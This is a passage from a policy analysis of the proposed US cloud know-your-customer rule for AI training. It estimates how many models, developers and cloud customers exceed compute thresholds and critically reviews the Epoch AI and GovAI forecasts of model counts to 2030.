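On the AI reports, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that providers cannot see what their customers run and so cannot know when one is training a model. It asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' certifications. The objection is weaker against a threshold in GPU-hours than against a duty to recognise a dangerous model. ITIF warned that a customer who knows the threshold can stay just below it, a problem that would apply to both.

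Together, the comments make a good case that BIS underestimated the cost of each programme and probably the number of checks. They include one alternative count of providers, which is also an upper bound, and no usable count of customers.

### Where the rule stands

Akin Gump expected BIS to issue a final rule with new obligations for providers and their foreign resellers. As of December 2026, BIS appears to have neither issued one nor formally withdrawn the proposal. AGORA's entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy of the document, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

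The proposal rests on two executive orders, one of which has been revoked. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) confirms the revocation of the 2023 AI order, which removed the instruction to require reports on AI training and identity checks by foreign resellers. Executive Order 13984 seems to have survived, since the March 2026 notice renewing the national emergency over foreign hacking still lists it among the steps taken under that emergency (Federal Register, 2026). Voci had asked the department in 2024 to split the proposal into one rule for each order. BIS could still finish the identity-check rule under the older order, but the checks would apply to every foreign account regardless of how much computing it used.

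## Counting models already trained above each threshold

BIS never received the quarterly reports it wanted from AI developers, but many developers publish enough about their models for outsiders to estimate how much computation was used to train them. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps the most comprehensive public database of these estimates. The April 2024 survey by Rahman and colleagues, which BIS cited in its draft rule, was part of this work. The database lists models, so counting cloud customers also requires grouping the models by developer and finding out whose chips each developer used.

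A model qualifies for the database if reliable documents show that it exists, learns from data and has actually been trained, according to Epoch AI's selection documentation, *Inclusion*. Staff follow news, company announcements and leaderboards, and run an automated search for new models every week. They mark a model as notable if it passes any one of several tests, such as state-of-the-art results, a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million. These tests have changed over time, so counts of notable models from different years are not quite comparable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gave the threshold for citations as 1,000. By June 2026 Epoch AI required 5,000, and a model that qualified on cost alone had to have cost at least 1% as much as the most expensive model to date.

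### How Epoch estimates a training run

Some developers report a FLOP total, which Epoch records. Otherwise it prefers to count the operations. A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is then:

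FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The total rises in proportion to the number of passes through the training data. For models that use only part of their network for each token, Epoch counts only the parameters in use.

The second method estimates training compute from the hardware, using the same formula that Avellar and Grunewald give to auditors. Epoch AI's *Estimation* ranks this method below counting operations because developers rarely disclose utilisation. Epoch usually has to assume a figure, typically between 30% and 50% for large runs.

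Meta disclosed enough about Llama 2-70B, a language model from 2023, for Epoch AI to use both methods. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so counting operations gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta also reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on NVIDIA's A100, which has a peak speed of about 312 trillion FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, that comes to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 9%, and both are well above 10^23 FLOP and below 10^24.

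Many leading developers disclose neither set of facts. For their language models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score. It takes the median across benchmarks as its final estimate. To test the method, Epoch withheld the known compute of some models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is accurate enough to place a model within an order of magnitude but can easily put one on the wrong side of a legal threshold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25.

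When even benchmarks don't help, Epoch relies on judgement. It included OpenAI's video generator Sora among the models above 10^25 FLOP because users preferred its output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less, and because OpenAI had more computing power.

Epoch AI labels its compute estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that the true value should be within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively, with 90% probability. It puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and marks the figure speculative, so the 90% range is about 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP. That range includes both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26.

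### The counts from 2024 to 2026

The table lists the published counts by date, except that the last two entries for late 2026 combine Epoch's 2025 list with its newer estimates.

| Date | Above 10^23 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 81 confirmed, 86 possible | – | 0 |
| April 2025 | – | about 30 | 2 |
| May 2025 | at least 324 | – | – |
| Mid-2025 | – | 33, with 22 more possible | 1, or 2 with Claude Opus 4 |
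| Late 2026 | 521, confirmed and possible together | at least 36 | 2, or 3 with Claude Opus 4 |

In the first survey, Rahman and colleagues searched leaderboards, a large online repository of downloadable models, and the web in 15 languages besides English. Their Chinese-language searches found many models they hadn't known about. Of the 81 confirmed models, 42 dated from 2023. Another 86 were "possible" models, which seemed large enough to qualify but had no confirmed training details.

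The figure of at least 324 comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a report mainly about forecasts, and refers to models "likely" to be above 10^23. The latest figure of 521, from Epoch AI's guide to its database, counts models that were or may have been trained at that scale. The comparable figure for April 2024 is 167 confirmed and possible models, so the count has roughly tripled in two and a half years. The guide covers 3,731 models in total, up from 3,545 on 13 June 2026. According to a student project, the *CPSC 573 Data Cleaning Report*, an earlier copy of the database with about 3,237 models had roughly 491 rows in its file of large-scale models.

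Kumar and Manning took their count of two models above 10^26 in April 2025 from Epoch. Epoch's list from a few months later has only one model released by that April with an estimate above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch may have lowered its estimate for the other. The later list also included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch's 2026 table of model capabilities gives no compute figure for it.

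In spring 2026, the trade site Tech Jack Solutions published two very different counts of models above 10^25 FLOP, 12 in April and more than 30 in May, and attributed both to Epoch. The higher figure matches Epoch's data but wasn't new, since Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had already given "over 30" for June 2025. The lower figure may count developers instead of models, because the 33 models on the 2025 list come from exactly 12 developers, though that could be a coincidence. Neither article is a good source for Epoch's numbers. The May article also gives the growth in frontier training compute as a factor of about 44 a year, roughly ten times the rates Epoch publishes, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

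Epoch AI's count of 33 covers publicly disclosed models from anywhere in the world that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP. It includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training and had not released, but excludes versions built on top of a model already on the list. Epoch's 2026 table adds three later models with speculative estimates above the threshold: xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25. These bring the total to 36, which is the best-supported figure for late 2026 but certainly too low.

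### Models without a number

The main reason is that developers have stopped disclosing compute and Epoch AI has mostly stopped estimating it. Epoch gives no training compute in the 2026 table for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3 Pro. More than 20 entries without a compute figure score higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's capability index.

Many of them must have used more than 10^25 FLOP, but we can't tell which ones from their scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, scores 149.7 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150.0, yet Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used almost seven times as much compute. DeepSeek's model also shows how fragile the count is. Epoch puts it at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold, with a margin of error of a factor of ten.

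The count of models above 10^26 FLOP may also be low because developers changed how they train models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from general data. If OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. The largest training run Epoch knows of is still Grok 4, from July 2025. It would be surprising if nobody had trained a larger model in the following 17 months, since Epoch finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

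Rahman and colleagues point out that a laboratory may train a large model and keep it secret, and that companies selling security software or business services seldom describe the models inside their products. They did not know how many such models they had missed. A cloud company would still see the training runs for these models in its billing records, so a public database is bound to undercount them.

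Post-training, the further training that turns a general model into, for instance, a chatbot or a coding assistant, complicates the count. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by post-training its V3 model, and Epoch AI counts the two as one model in its forecasts, partly because such variants are numerous and hard to track. A customer who only post-trains other people's models could therefore use a great deal of compute without adding to the count.

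Counting every variant would make the opposite mistake, because Epoch AI defines a model's training compute as the total for the original training and the later adjustment. If a small firm adjusts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the resulting model is above 10^25 however little compute the firm adds. An adjustment of 10^21 FLOP would take about 700 hours on one H100 and cost roughly $1,900 at the October transaction price, too little to give a cloud company reason to examine the purchase.

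Coverage is also thin for models trained with far less compute than the largest run. Of the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, Epoch AI considered 156 notable, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate. A count of only those 84 would have missed about three-quarters of the models Epoch knew about. Small models often take years to get enough citations to qualify as notable, while models near the frontier tend to qualify immediately through their cost or results. Chinese models have also been less likely to count as notable, which is why Epoch AI used its full database to study China's training compute.

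### From models to developers

Thirteen companies developed the 36 models. They are the 12 on the 2025 list and Alibaba. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic developed 20 of the models.

This count of developers is probably more reliable than the count of models. The 20-odd high-scoring entries with no compute figure come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, and only Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, is not already among the 13. Filling in the missing figures could therefore add many models but only one developer.

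Errors matter more for models near the threshold. If every estimate were 2.2 times too high, the average error of the benchmark method, six developers would drop out: Alibaba, Aramco, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral and NVIDIA. That is a harsh test, since Inflection reported its own figure and Epoch calculated Huawei's and NVIDIA's from disclosed details. If the estimates were too low by the same factor, DeepSeek and Moonshot would be added. A reasonable range is therefore 7 to 15 developers worldwide that have announced a model above 10^25 FLOP. The 22 models that Epoch could not rule out might add a few more developers, such as the maker of the Chinese video generator Kling.

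### From developers to cloud customers

Few developers name the data centre where they trained a model. A March 2026 copy of Epoch's files at DataHub, a site that hosts datasets, has columns for the cloud vendor and data centre behind each training run. Epoch's guide gives the share of rows filled for dozens of other columns, but not for these two. Databases of large computing clusters don't reliably show where a model was trained either, because many clusters serve remote customers, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a cluster's location need not show who uses it.

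The table therefore sorts developers by what is public about their hardware and partnerships. The last column gives a rough judgement of how well the evidence supports each entry.

| Developer | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Whose chips | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 | 0 | Microsoft's, an investor and partner | Good for early models, weaker for later ones |
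| Google | 6 | 0 | Its own | Good |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0 or 1 | Amazon's and Google's, both investors | Good |
| xAI | 3 | 2 | Its own | Good for Grok-3, doubtful for Grok-2 |
| Meta | 2 | 0 | Its own | Good |
| Mistral | 2 | 0 | Rented as an ordinary customer | Fair |
| Inflection | 2 | 0 | Probably rented | Weak |
| Zhipu | 2 | 0 | Unclear | – |
| Alibaba | 1 | 0 | Its own, as a cloud company | Good |
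| NVIDIA | 1 | 0 | Its own | Good |
| ByteDance | 1 | 0 | Probably its own | Fair |
| Huawei | 1 | 0 | Probably its own | Fair |
| Aramco | 1 | 0 | Unclear | – |

For some of these entries, it is easy to tell whether the developer rented its computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta are two of the five companies that hold about 71% of the world's AI computing power. xAI trained Grok-3 on Colossus, its own cluster in Memphis, but it released Grok-2 before Colossus was running and may have rented chips to train it. Huawei makes AI chips and, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, has a data centre full of them in Inner Mongolia, so it is unlikely to rent from another cloud provider.

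The evidence on Mistral, a French developer, is indirect. Epoch AI estimated the compute behind Mistral Large by dividing its known training cost by the prices of Scaleway, a French cloud company. This calculation makes sense only if Mistral rented its chips, but it doesn't prove that Scaleway supplied them. Inflection, a start-up backed by Microsoft and NVIDIA, very probably rented too, and might belong with the developers that used an investor's cloud. For Zhipu, a Chinese start-up, and Aramco, the Saudi oil company, any entry would be a guess.

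Seven of the 13 developers, accounting for 15 of the 36 models, thus seem to have trained mostly on their own hardware. Heim and colleagues' proposal would cover them as compute providers, but no cloud company would list them as customers for these runs. It is reasonably certain that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral were cloud customers. Adding Inflection, Zhipu and Aramco makes six, and xAI would be a seventh if it rented chips for Grok-2.

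The 36 known models above 10^25 FLOP therefore give a count of between three and seven cloud customers. Adding up the cloud providers' own lists would give one more, because Amazon and Google would both list Anthropic. Microsoft would learn little from due diligence on OpenAI, as would Amazon from due diligence on Anthropic, because each had already examined the company closely enough to invest billions in it. Cloud providers would learn the most from checking the remaining one to five customers.

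The range is cumulative and goes back to GPT-4 in March 2023, so a cloud company might have seen fewer in any one year. It also includes only customers that passed the threshold with an announced training run. A rule that added up all of a customer's GPU-hours would also cover companies that passed 10^25 FLOP through inference alone, and a database of models can't show how many such companies there are.

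Published estimates put at most one cloud customer above 10^26 FLOP. xAI trained Grok-3 on its own cluster, and presumably Grok 4 as well, so the only possible cloud customer is Anthropic, based on one speculative estimate that Epoch no longer shows. None of the developers with estimates above that level is foreign, so the 2023 executive order's duty to report foreign customers at 10^26 FLOP would have produced no reports on any training run with a published estimate. At most three foreign customers of American clouds would have exceeded 10^25 FLOP: Mistral, Zhipu and Aramco. That makes it even less likely that BIS's 500 unexplained notifications were reports of AI training.

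Estimating Anthropic's compute from its spending gives a very different result. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that had gone on H100s at $2.74 to $5.97 an hour, it would have bought 2.4 × 10^27 to 5.3 × 10^27 FLOP, at least 24 times the 10^26 threshold. Much of the money went on inference and experiments, and some on things other than chip time. Even so, Anthropic is plainly above 10^26 as a customer, whatever the true figure for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI almost certainly is too. At this threshold, whether a rule counts single training runs or total use matters more than the gaps in the model database.

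At 10^23 FLOP, the same conversion would require tracing the hardware behind 521 models, many of them from little-known developers. Almost all probably come from companies, since Rahman and colleagues attributed 71 of their 81 confirmed models to industry alone and two to universities alone. The number of developers must be well below 521, because large companies release many models. But the number of customers could be far higher, since many firms can afford a training run of this size and never announce a model.

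*Thomson* (2026) describes the kind of project a cloud company would find at this level, in which a developer trained existing models further. The larger resulting model, Thomson-1.0-Large, used about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and 88,000 hours on NVIDIA's B200 chips, which would cost about $1.1 million at Amazon's August 2026 price. These figures imply utilisation of about 65%, which is unusually high. A provider that saw only the hours and assumed 40% utilisation would have estimated 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, still nearly three times the threshold. Epoch would not count this as a separate model in its forecasts because it was built on another developer's model, but a cloud company would still have one more customer to check.

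## Epoch AI's forecast to 2030

In May 2025 Epoch AI used its database of past models to project how many notable models would pass each compute threshold by 2030. Its central projection for 10^26 FLOP rises from about 10 models at the start of 2026 to 235 at the start of 2030. Epoch concluded that a regulator with a fixed threshold would need either far more capacity or a threshold that rises over time.

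### How the projection works

Epoch simulates each future year in five steps:

1. It multiplies the investment in the largest training cluster by the computing speed that a dollar buys and by the length of the run, which gives the FLOP of the largest run.
2. It takes the historical distribution of training compute, with each model's compute expressed as a fraction of the largest run's.
3. It reshapes this distribution so that an assumed number of models fall within a factor of ten of the largest run.
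4. It draws the year's models at random from the reshaped distribution, using an assumed total number of notable models.
5. It counts the models above each threshold and adds them to the totals from earlier years.

Epoch estimates that the largest cluster at the start of 2025 cost about $3 billion, including chips, servers and networking but not buildings. An H100 with its share of that equipment cost $24,000 to $48,000, so $3 billion buys about 83,000 of them at the midpoint price of $36,000. Epoch assumes that each chip achieves roughly 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s in practice and that the run lasts 100 days, which gives 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Colossus, where xAI trained Grok-3, cost an estimated $4 billion. The same calculation for Colossus gives 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Epoch's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3. The match is weak evidence for the method, because Epoch based the 100 days partly on Grok-3.

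For later years, Epoch assumes that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much speed each year, because chips get about 1.4 times faster but also cost more. In the median case, training runs lengthen by about 13% a year at first.

The distribution in the second step comes from notable models of 2010 to 2024. Epoch fits a trend line to their training compute, measures how far each model lies above or below the line, and rescales the results so that the largest run equals 1. The distribution is heavy-tailed, with a few models near the top and many that used far less. Epoch found no clear trend in the distribution's shape over time, but it varies from year to year. Using the 2010 distribution instead of the 2017 one can change the projected counts by up to a factor of two.

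A hypothetical year with 100 models, the largest of which uses 10^28 FLOP, shows how the assumptions interact. Ten models are above 10^27 FLOP, 20 are between 10^26 and 10^27, 30 are between 10^25 and 10^26, 25 are in the next band down, and 15 are lower still. Each row after the first changes one assumption. Where the number of models changes, the models below the top band are split among the lower bands in the same proportions as before.

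| Assumption | Above 10^27 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 20 models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 20 | 38 | 64 |
| 200 models in total, still 10 near the top | 10 | 52 | 116 |
| Largest run ten times bigger | 30 | 60 | 85 |

Extra competitors near the frontier double the count at 10^27 FLOP but hardly change it at 10^25. A larger industry mainly affects the count at 10^25. The assumption a regulator most needs to get right therefore depends on the threshold it picks.

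### Three scenarios

Epoch ran the projection for a median scenario and two that it considers plausible extremes. The scenarios differ in three inputs, whose 2030 values are given here.

| Input in 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in the year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
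| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |

In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction in 2025, but disappointing progress stops them from building larger ones. The number of notable models grows by only three or four a year. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many developers can afford to train near the frontier.

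The median scenario continues past trends, with 18% annual growth in notable models and 11% in models near the largest run. Epoch also describes the investment figure as an extrapolation of roughly threefold annual growth, but growing from $3 billion to $200 billion in five years requires only about 2.3-fold annual growth. Threefold growth would reach $729 billion.

Staff judgement also shaped the scenarios. Thirteen Epoch employees gave forecasts in March 2025, and the chosen paths for investment and near-frontier models roughly match their averages. The aggressive scenario assumes that 18% of notable models are near the largest run, a share Epoch chose mainly because it reproduces an optimistic staff forecast from 2024. Epoch gives no probabilities for the outer scenarios and concedes the conservative one, which combines low investment with few competitors, isn't necessarily likely.

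The results, counting all models up to the start of each year, are as follows.

| Result | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 | – | about 10 | – |
| Above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP by 2028 | – | about 80 | – |
| Above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP by 2030 | – | over 100 | – |
| First model above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

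Raising the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP delays the first models to exceed it by only about a year in the median scenario, so a regulator who raised it once would soon face the same problem again. Kumar and Manning's forecast, published a month before Epoch's, gives a median of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, a number Epoch's forecast reaches about a year earlier.

For staffing, the number of new models each year matters more than the running total. The median scenario adds about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP in 2025, 20 in 2026, 50 in 2027, and nearly 80 a year in 2028 and 2029. Epoch's trend for notable models with a compute estimate starts at 61 in 2025 and grows by 18% a year. On that trend, the share above 10^26 FLOP rises from about a sixth in 2025 to roughly 70% in 2028 and 2029. Once most notable models are above the threshold, the yearly count above it can grow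 only about as fast as the number of notable models, which helps explain why Epoch's curve flattens.

### Which assumptions matter, and when

Epoch tested the projection by moving one input at a time from its low value to its high value and recording the change in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. The number of models near the largest run has a large effect at first but little effect by 2030, because after 2028 the largest runs are well above 10^26 FLOP in all three scenarios and most models above that level are no longer near the frontier. The total number of notable models becomes more important over the same period, and the shape of the distribution matters throughout.

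Investment has a smaller effect, and hardware efficiency and run length have hardly any. Epoch explains that its uncertainty about hardware and run length spans a factor of 3 to 10, compared with a factor of about 300 for investment in 2030. But $1 trillion is about 33 times $30 billion, so the 300 may be a mistake or left over from an earlier draft. A corrected figure would probably not change the ranking.

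A regulator setting a threshold at the frontier therefore needs to know how many close competitors the leading developer has. If the threshold stays fixed for five years, the regulator needs to know how many organisations train sizeable models. That number is harder to observe because smaller developers attract less attention.

### The power check

Epoch first assumed an investment of about $300 billion in the largest cluster in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. It then added up the compute of all the projected models and estimated how much electricity the chips would need. The electricity total for 2030 was too high in both scenarios, so Epoch cut the investment to $200 billion and $1 trillion.

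After the cut, training all the notable models of 2030 would take around 50 gigawatts (GW) in the median scenario and 700 GW in the aggressive one. Epoch expected about 100 GW of capacity worldwide for all AI uses by then. The median scenario would use half of that for training, which seems feasible. The aggressive one would need seven times the expected total, and its hardware could cost $13 trillion, almost half the annual output of the US economy. Epoch calls the aggressive scenario plausible but unlikely, which seems to overstate its plausibility.

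In later work with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest single training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. It puts the capital cost of the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at $35 billion for about 1.1 GW. At that rate, $200 billion would pay for about 6 GW, which is within the estimated range, and $1 trillion would pay for about 31 GW, which is well above it. The comparison is rough because the $35 billion covers more than computing hardware.

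Power limits are less of a constraint on how many models pass 10^26 FLOP. New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, at about 1.6 kilowatts per H100. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP requires 32,000 H100s, which would draw about 50 megawatts at that rate. If developers trained 80 such models a year, spread evenly, about 20 would be training at any time and would draw 1 gigawatt in total. An electricity shortage could therefore stop someone from building a $1 trillion cluster and still leave hundreds of models above the threshold.

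### How well the method predicted the past

Epoch also ran a simplified version of the method on historical data. With data up to 2022, its predictions of the number of new models in 2024 were off by 5 on average, across the four highest thresholds it tested. With data up to 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5 models.

Comparing these errors with the projection of 235 makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the errors are for a single year's releases and the 235 is a running total. At a high threshold, an error of five could be as large as the count. Both tests also predict the same year from different starting points, so they check the method against only one past outcome.

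The back-test also skips part of the projection, because Epoch extrapolated the trend in training compute directly instead of rebuilding it from investment, hardware and run length. The result gives some support to the assumption that the distribution of compute keeps its shape, but it cannot show whether a $200 billion cluster is a reasonable expectation. Epoch also checked the predictions against its own database, so the test excluded any models the database lacked.

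### Why the count could be four times too low

Epoch's projection counts only notable models with a compute estimate, which made up about a quarter of the models it knew of above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. Epoch therefore warns that, for thresholds well below the compute of the largest training run, the true number of models could be four times its projection or more.

Epoch presents this mainly as a problem for thresholds such as 10^23, but by 2030 it could apply to 10^26 as well. The median scenario's inputs imply that the largest run of 2030 would use roughly 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects a similar scale, with the largest models using a thousand times as much compute as those of 2025. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would then be about as far below the frontier as a 10^23 model was in 2025. If Epoch's coverage at 10^26 were as thin as at 10^23, 235 notable models would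 imply about 900 models in all.

The true multiple is probably lower. A run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $190,000 at the October 2026 transaction price. Even if rental prices fall by a quarter to a third each year, a run of 10^26 FLOP will cost around $50 million to $75 million at the start of 2030. Far fewer organisations can spend that much, and those that do have more reason to publicise the result. Some of their models would still be missing from the database, since a model that cost a thousandth as much as the leader's would fail Epoch's current cost test for notability.

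Epoch is less worried about notable models whose compute it can't estimate. In 2023, it had estimates for 44 of 70 notable models. Extrapolating both numbers to 2030 gives estimates for 140 of 155, which nearly closes the gap. This argument is weak because the two trends can't both continue. If they did, the number of notable models with estimates would exceed the total number of notable models by about 2032. Developers have also become more secretive since Epoch made the projection, which widens the gap.

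### What has changed since May 2025

Epoch AI appears not to have revised the projection. The ten most recent items on its *AI scaling* page, dated April to November 2026, include no new forecast of model counts.

Epoch AI has updated several of the forecast's inputs, mostly upwards. *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the compute behind leading language models at fivefold a year, compared with 4.6-fold in the median scenario. Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, well above the 30% that Epoch AI assumed. Longer training runs may stop adding to compute growth sooner, because Epoch AI now expects the longest runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. The changes to hardware and run length alone would have little effect on the count.

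Investment is close to the median scenario. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. Better chips account for part of that growth, so spending on the largest site must have grown by about 2.2 to 2.5 times a year. The median scenario requires 2.3. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about twice the computing power of New Carlisle, so its hardware very likely cost more than the $30 billion at which the conservative scenario levels off.

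Training runs have not kept up with the data centres. Epoch's published estimates still put only two or three models above 10^26 FLOP, compared with the 30 it projected for the start of 2027. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) partly explains the gap. From late 2024, developers found that a model post-trained to reason through problems could match an ordinary model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. They focused on post-training and kept their models fairly small.

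In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so these models used less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, short of the 10^26 threshold. Epoch expected this pause in compute growth to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total. If so, the projected models may arrive later than forecast, and many could arrive around the same time.

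### From models to customers

Epoch forecasts the number of models, leaves the number of developers to future work, and doesn't discuss cloud customers. The 36 existing models above 10^25 FLOP came from 13 developers, three to seven of which were cloud customers. If the same ratios held for Epoch's median forecast of 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, those models would come from about 85 developers, including 20 to 46 cloud customers. The outer scenarios widen the range for cloud customers to between 5 and about 100.

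Those figures depend on the ratio of customers to models, which will probably change. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic developed more than half of the 36 models. By 2030, many smaller developers would be able to train models with 10^26 FLOP. They release fewer models each and are more likely to rent their chips, and both differences would raise the number of customers per model. Companies that train new models every few months could lower it.

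The projection also counts only the final training of each model, but cloud customers pay for much more computing than that. Epoch estimated from press reports that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, while training Grok 4, the largest known run, cost around $500 million. Most of the difference goes to experiments and models that are never released.

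Some of this extra computing contributes directly to a model but is not counted in its total. Epoch AI, in an article with writers from Google DeepMind, describes distillation, in which a small model learns by imitating a larger one. Compute totals usually count the small model's training but not the large one's. Epoch's totals also exclude the computing that developers use to generate artificial training text, which for Microsoft's phi-4 was about a quarter of the pretraining budget. A developer can therefore keep every model below 10^26 FLOP while its total use as a customer easily exceeds that amount. The article suggests regulating organisations as one alternative to regulating models, and a threshold on a customer's total use would come close to that.

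Many heavy users of computing may not train large models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta probably used less than half. Some of the remainder runs Google's and Meta's other products, but the rest belongs to companies that a forecast of notable models would largely miss.

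Epoch's list of large data centres names five companies that use sites they don't own: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the coding-tool company Cursor and the Emirati AI company G42. Microsoft, Cursor and G42 are not among the 13 developers with a known model above 10^25 FLOP. The list doesn't show how much of each site a company uses, and it leaves the user blank for several sites, including a Texas site owned by the specialist cloud company CoreWeave and an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam.

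## The GovAI forecast to 2028 and thresholds relative to the largest run

Kumar and Manning published their April 2025 forecast through the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Unlike Epoch, they started by estimating how much compute the whole industry would put into training, then estimated how many models that would be enough to train. They also counted the models above a threshold that rises with the largest training run, and found that this count barely changes from year to year.

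### From a stock of compute to a count of models

For each year, the forecast goes through five steps:

1. Estimate the total stock of AI compute, which grows about 4.1-fold a year.
2. Assign 40% of it, and 30% in later years, to training models that developers release.
3. Set the size of the largest model by drawing its share of that training compute from a range of 5% to 50%.
4. Divide the training compute among size classes using a slope, k, drawn from between 0.9 and 1.1.
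5. Work out how many models the compute in each class would pay for.

The slope, k, describes how quickly training compute falls off below the largest model. At k = 1, all models less than a tenth the size of the largest together use a tenth of the year's training compute, and all those less than a hundredth its size together use a hundredth. Small changes in k have little effect on the share used by the largest models. Models within a factor of ten of the largest use 87% of the compute at k = 0.9 and 92% at k = 1.1.

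In 2023, training runs used about 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in total. The largest, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 37% of the total. About 90% of the total, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, went to models trained with at least a tenth of Gemini Ultra's compute. Epoch AI lists three other 2023 models at or above 10^25 FLOP: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Inflection-2. Together with Gemini Ultra, they used 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, which leaves a little under 2 × 10^25 of the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for models between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

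At k = 1 the arithmetic has a shortcut. Each step down by a factor of ten has a tenth as much compute to spend on models a tenth as large, so every step contains the same number of models. If s is the largest model's share of the year's training compute, then:

new models above a threshold = (2.3 / s) × log10(largest run / threshold)

The logarithm is the number of factors of ten between the largest run and the threshold. For 2023, with s at 37% and a threshold of 10^25, the formula gives 4.3 models, and Epoch lists four.

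The table applies the shortcut up to 2028. It assumes 4.1-fold growth from the 2023 total, a constant share of compute for training, and an s of 16% (the middle of the 5% to 50% range on a logarithmic scale) from 2024. The last two rows give Kumar and Manning's own results.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New above 10^25 | New above 10^26 | New above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
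| 2024 | 9 × 10^25 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 23 | 8 | 0 |
| 2026 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 32 | 17 | 2 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 40 | 26 | 11 |
| 2028 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 49 | 35 | 20 |
| Total by the end of 2028, before rounding | | 162 | 86 | 34 |
| Kumar and Manning's median | | 165 | 81 | – |
| Kumar and Manning's 90% interval | | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 | – |

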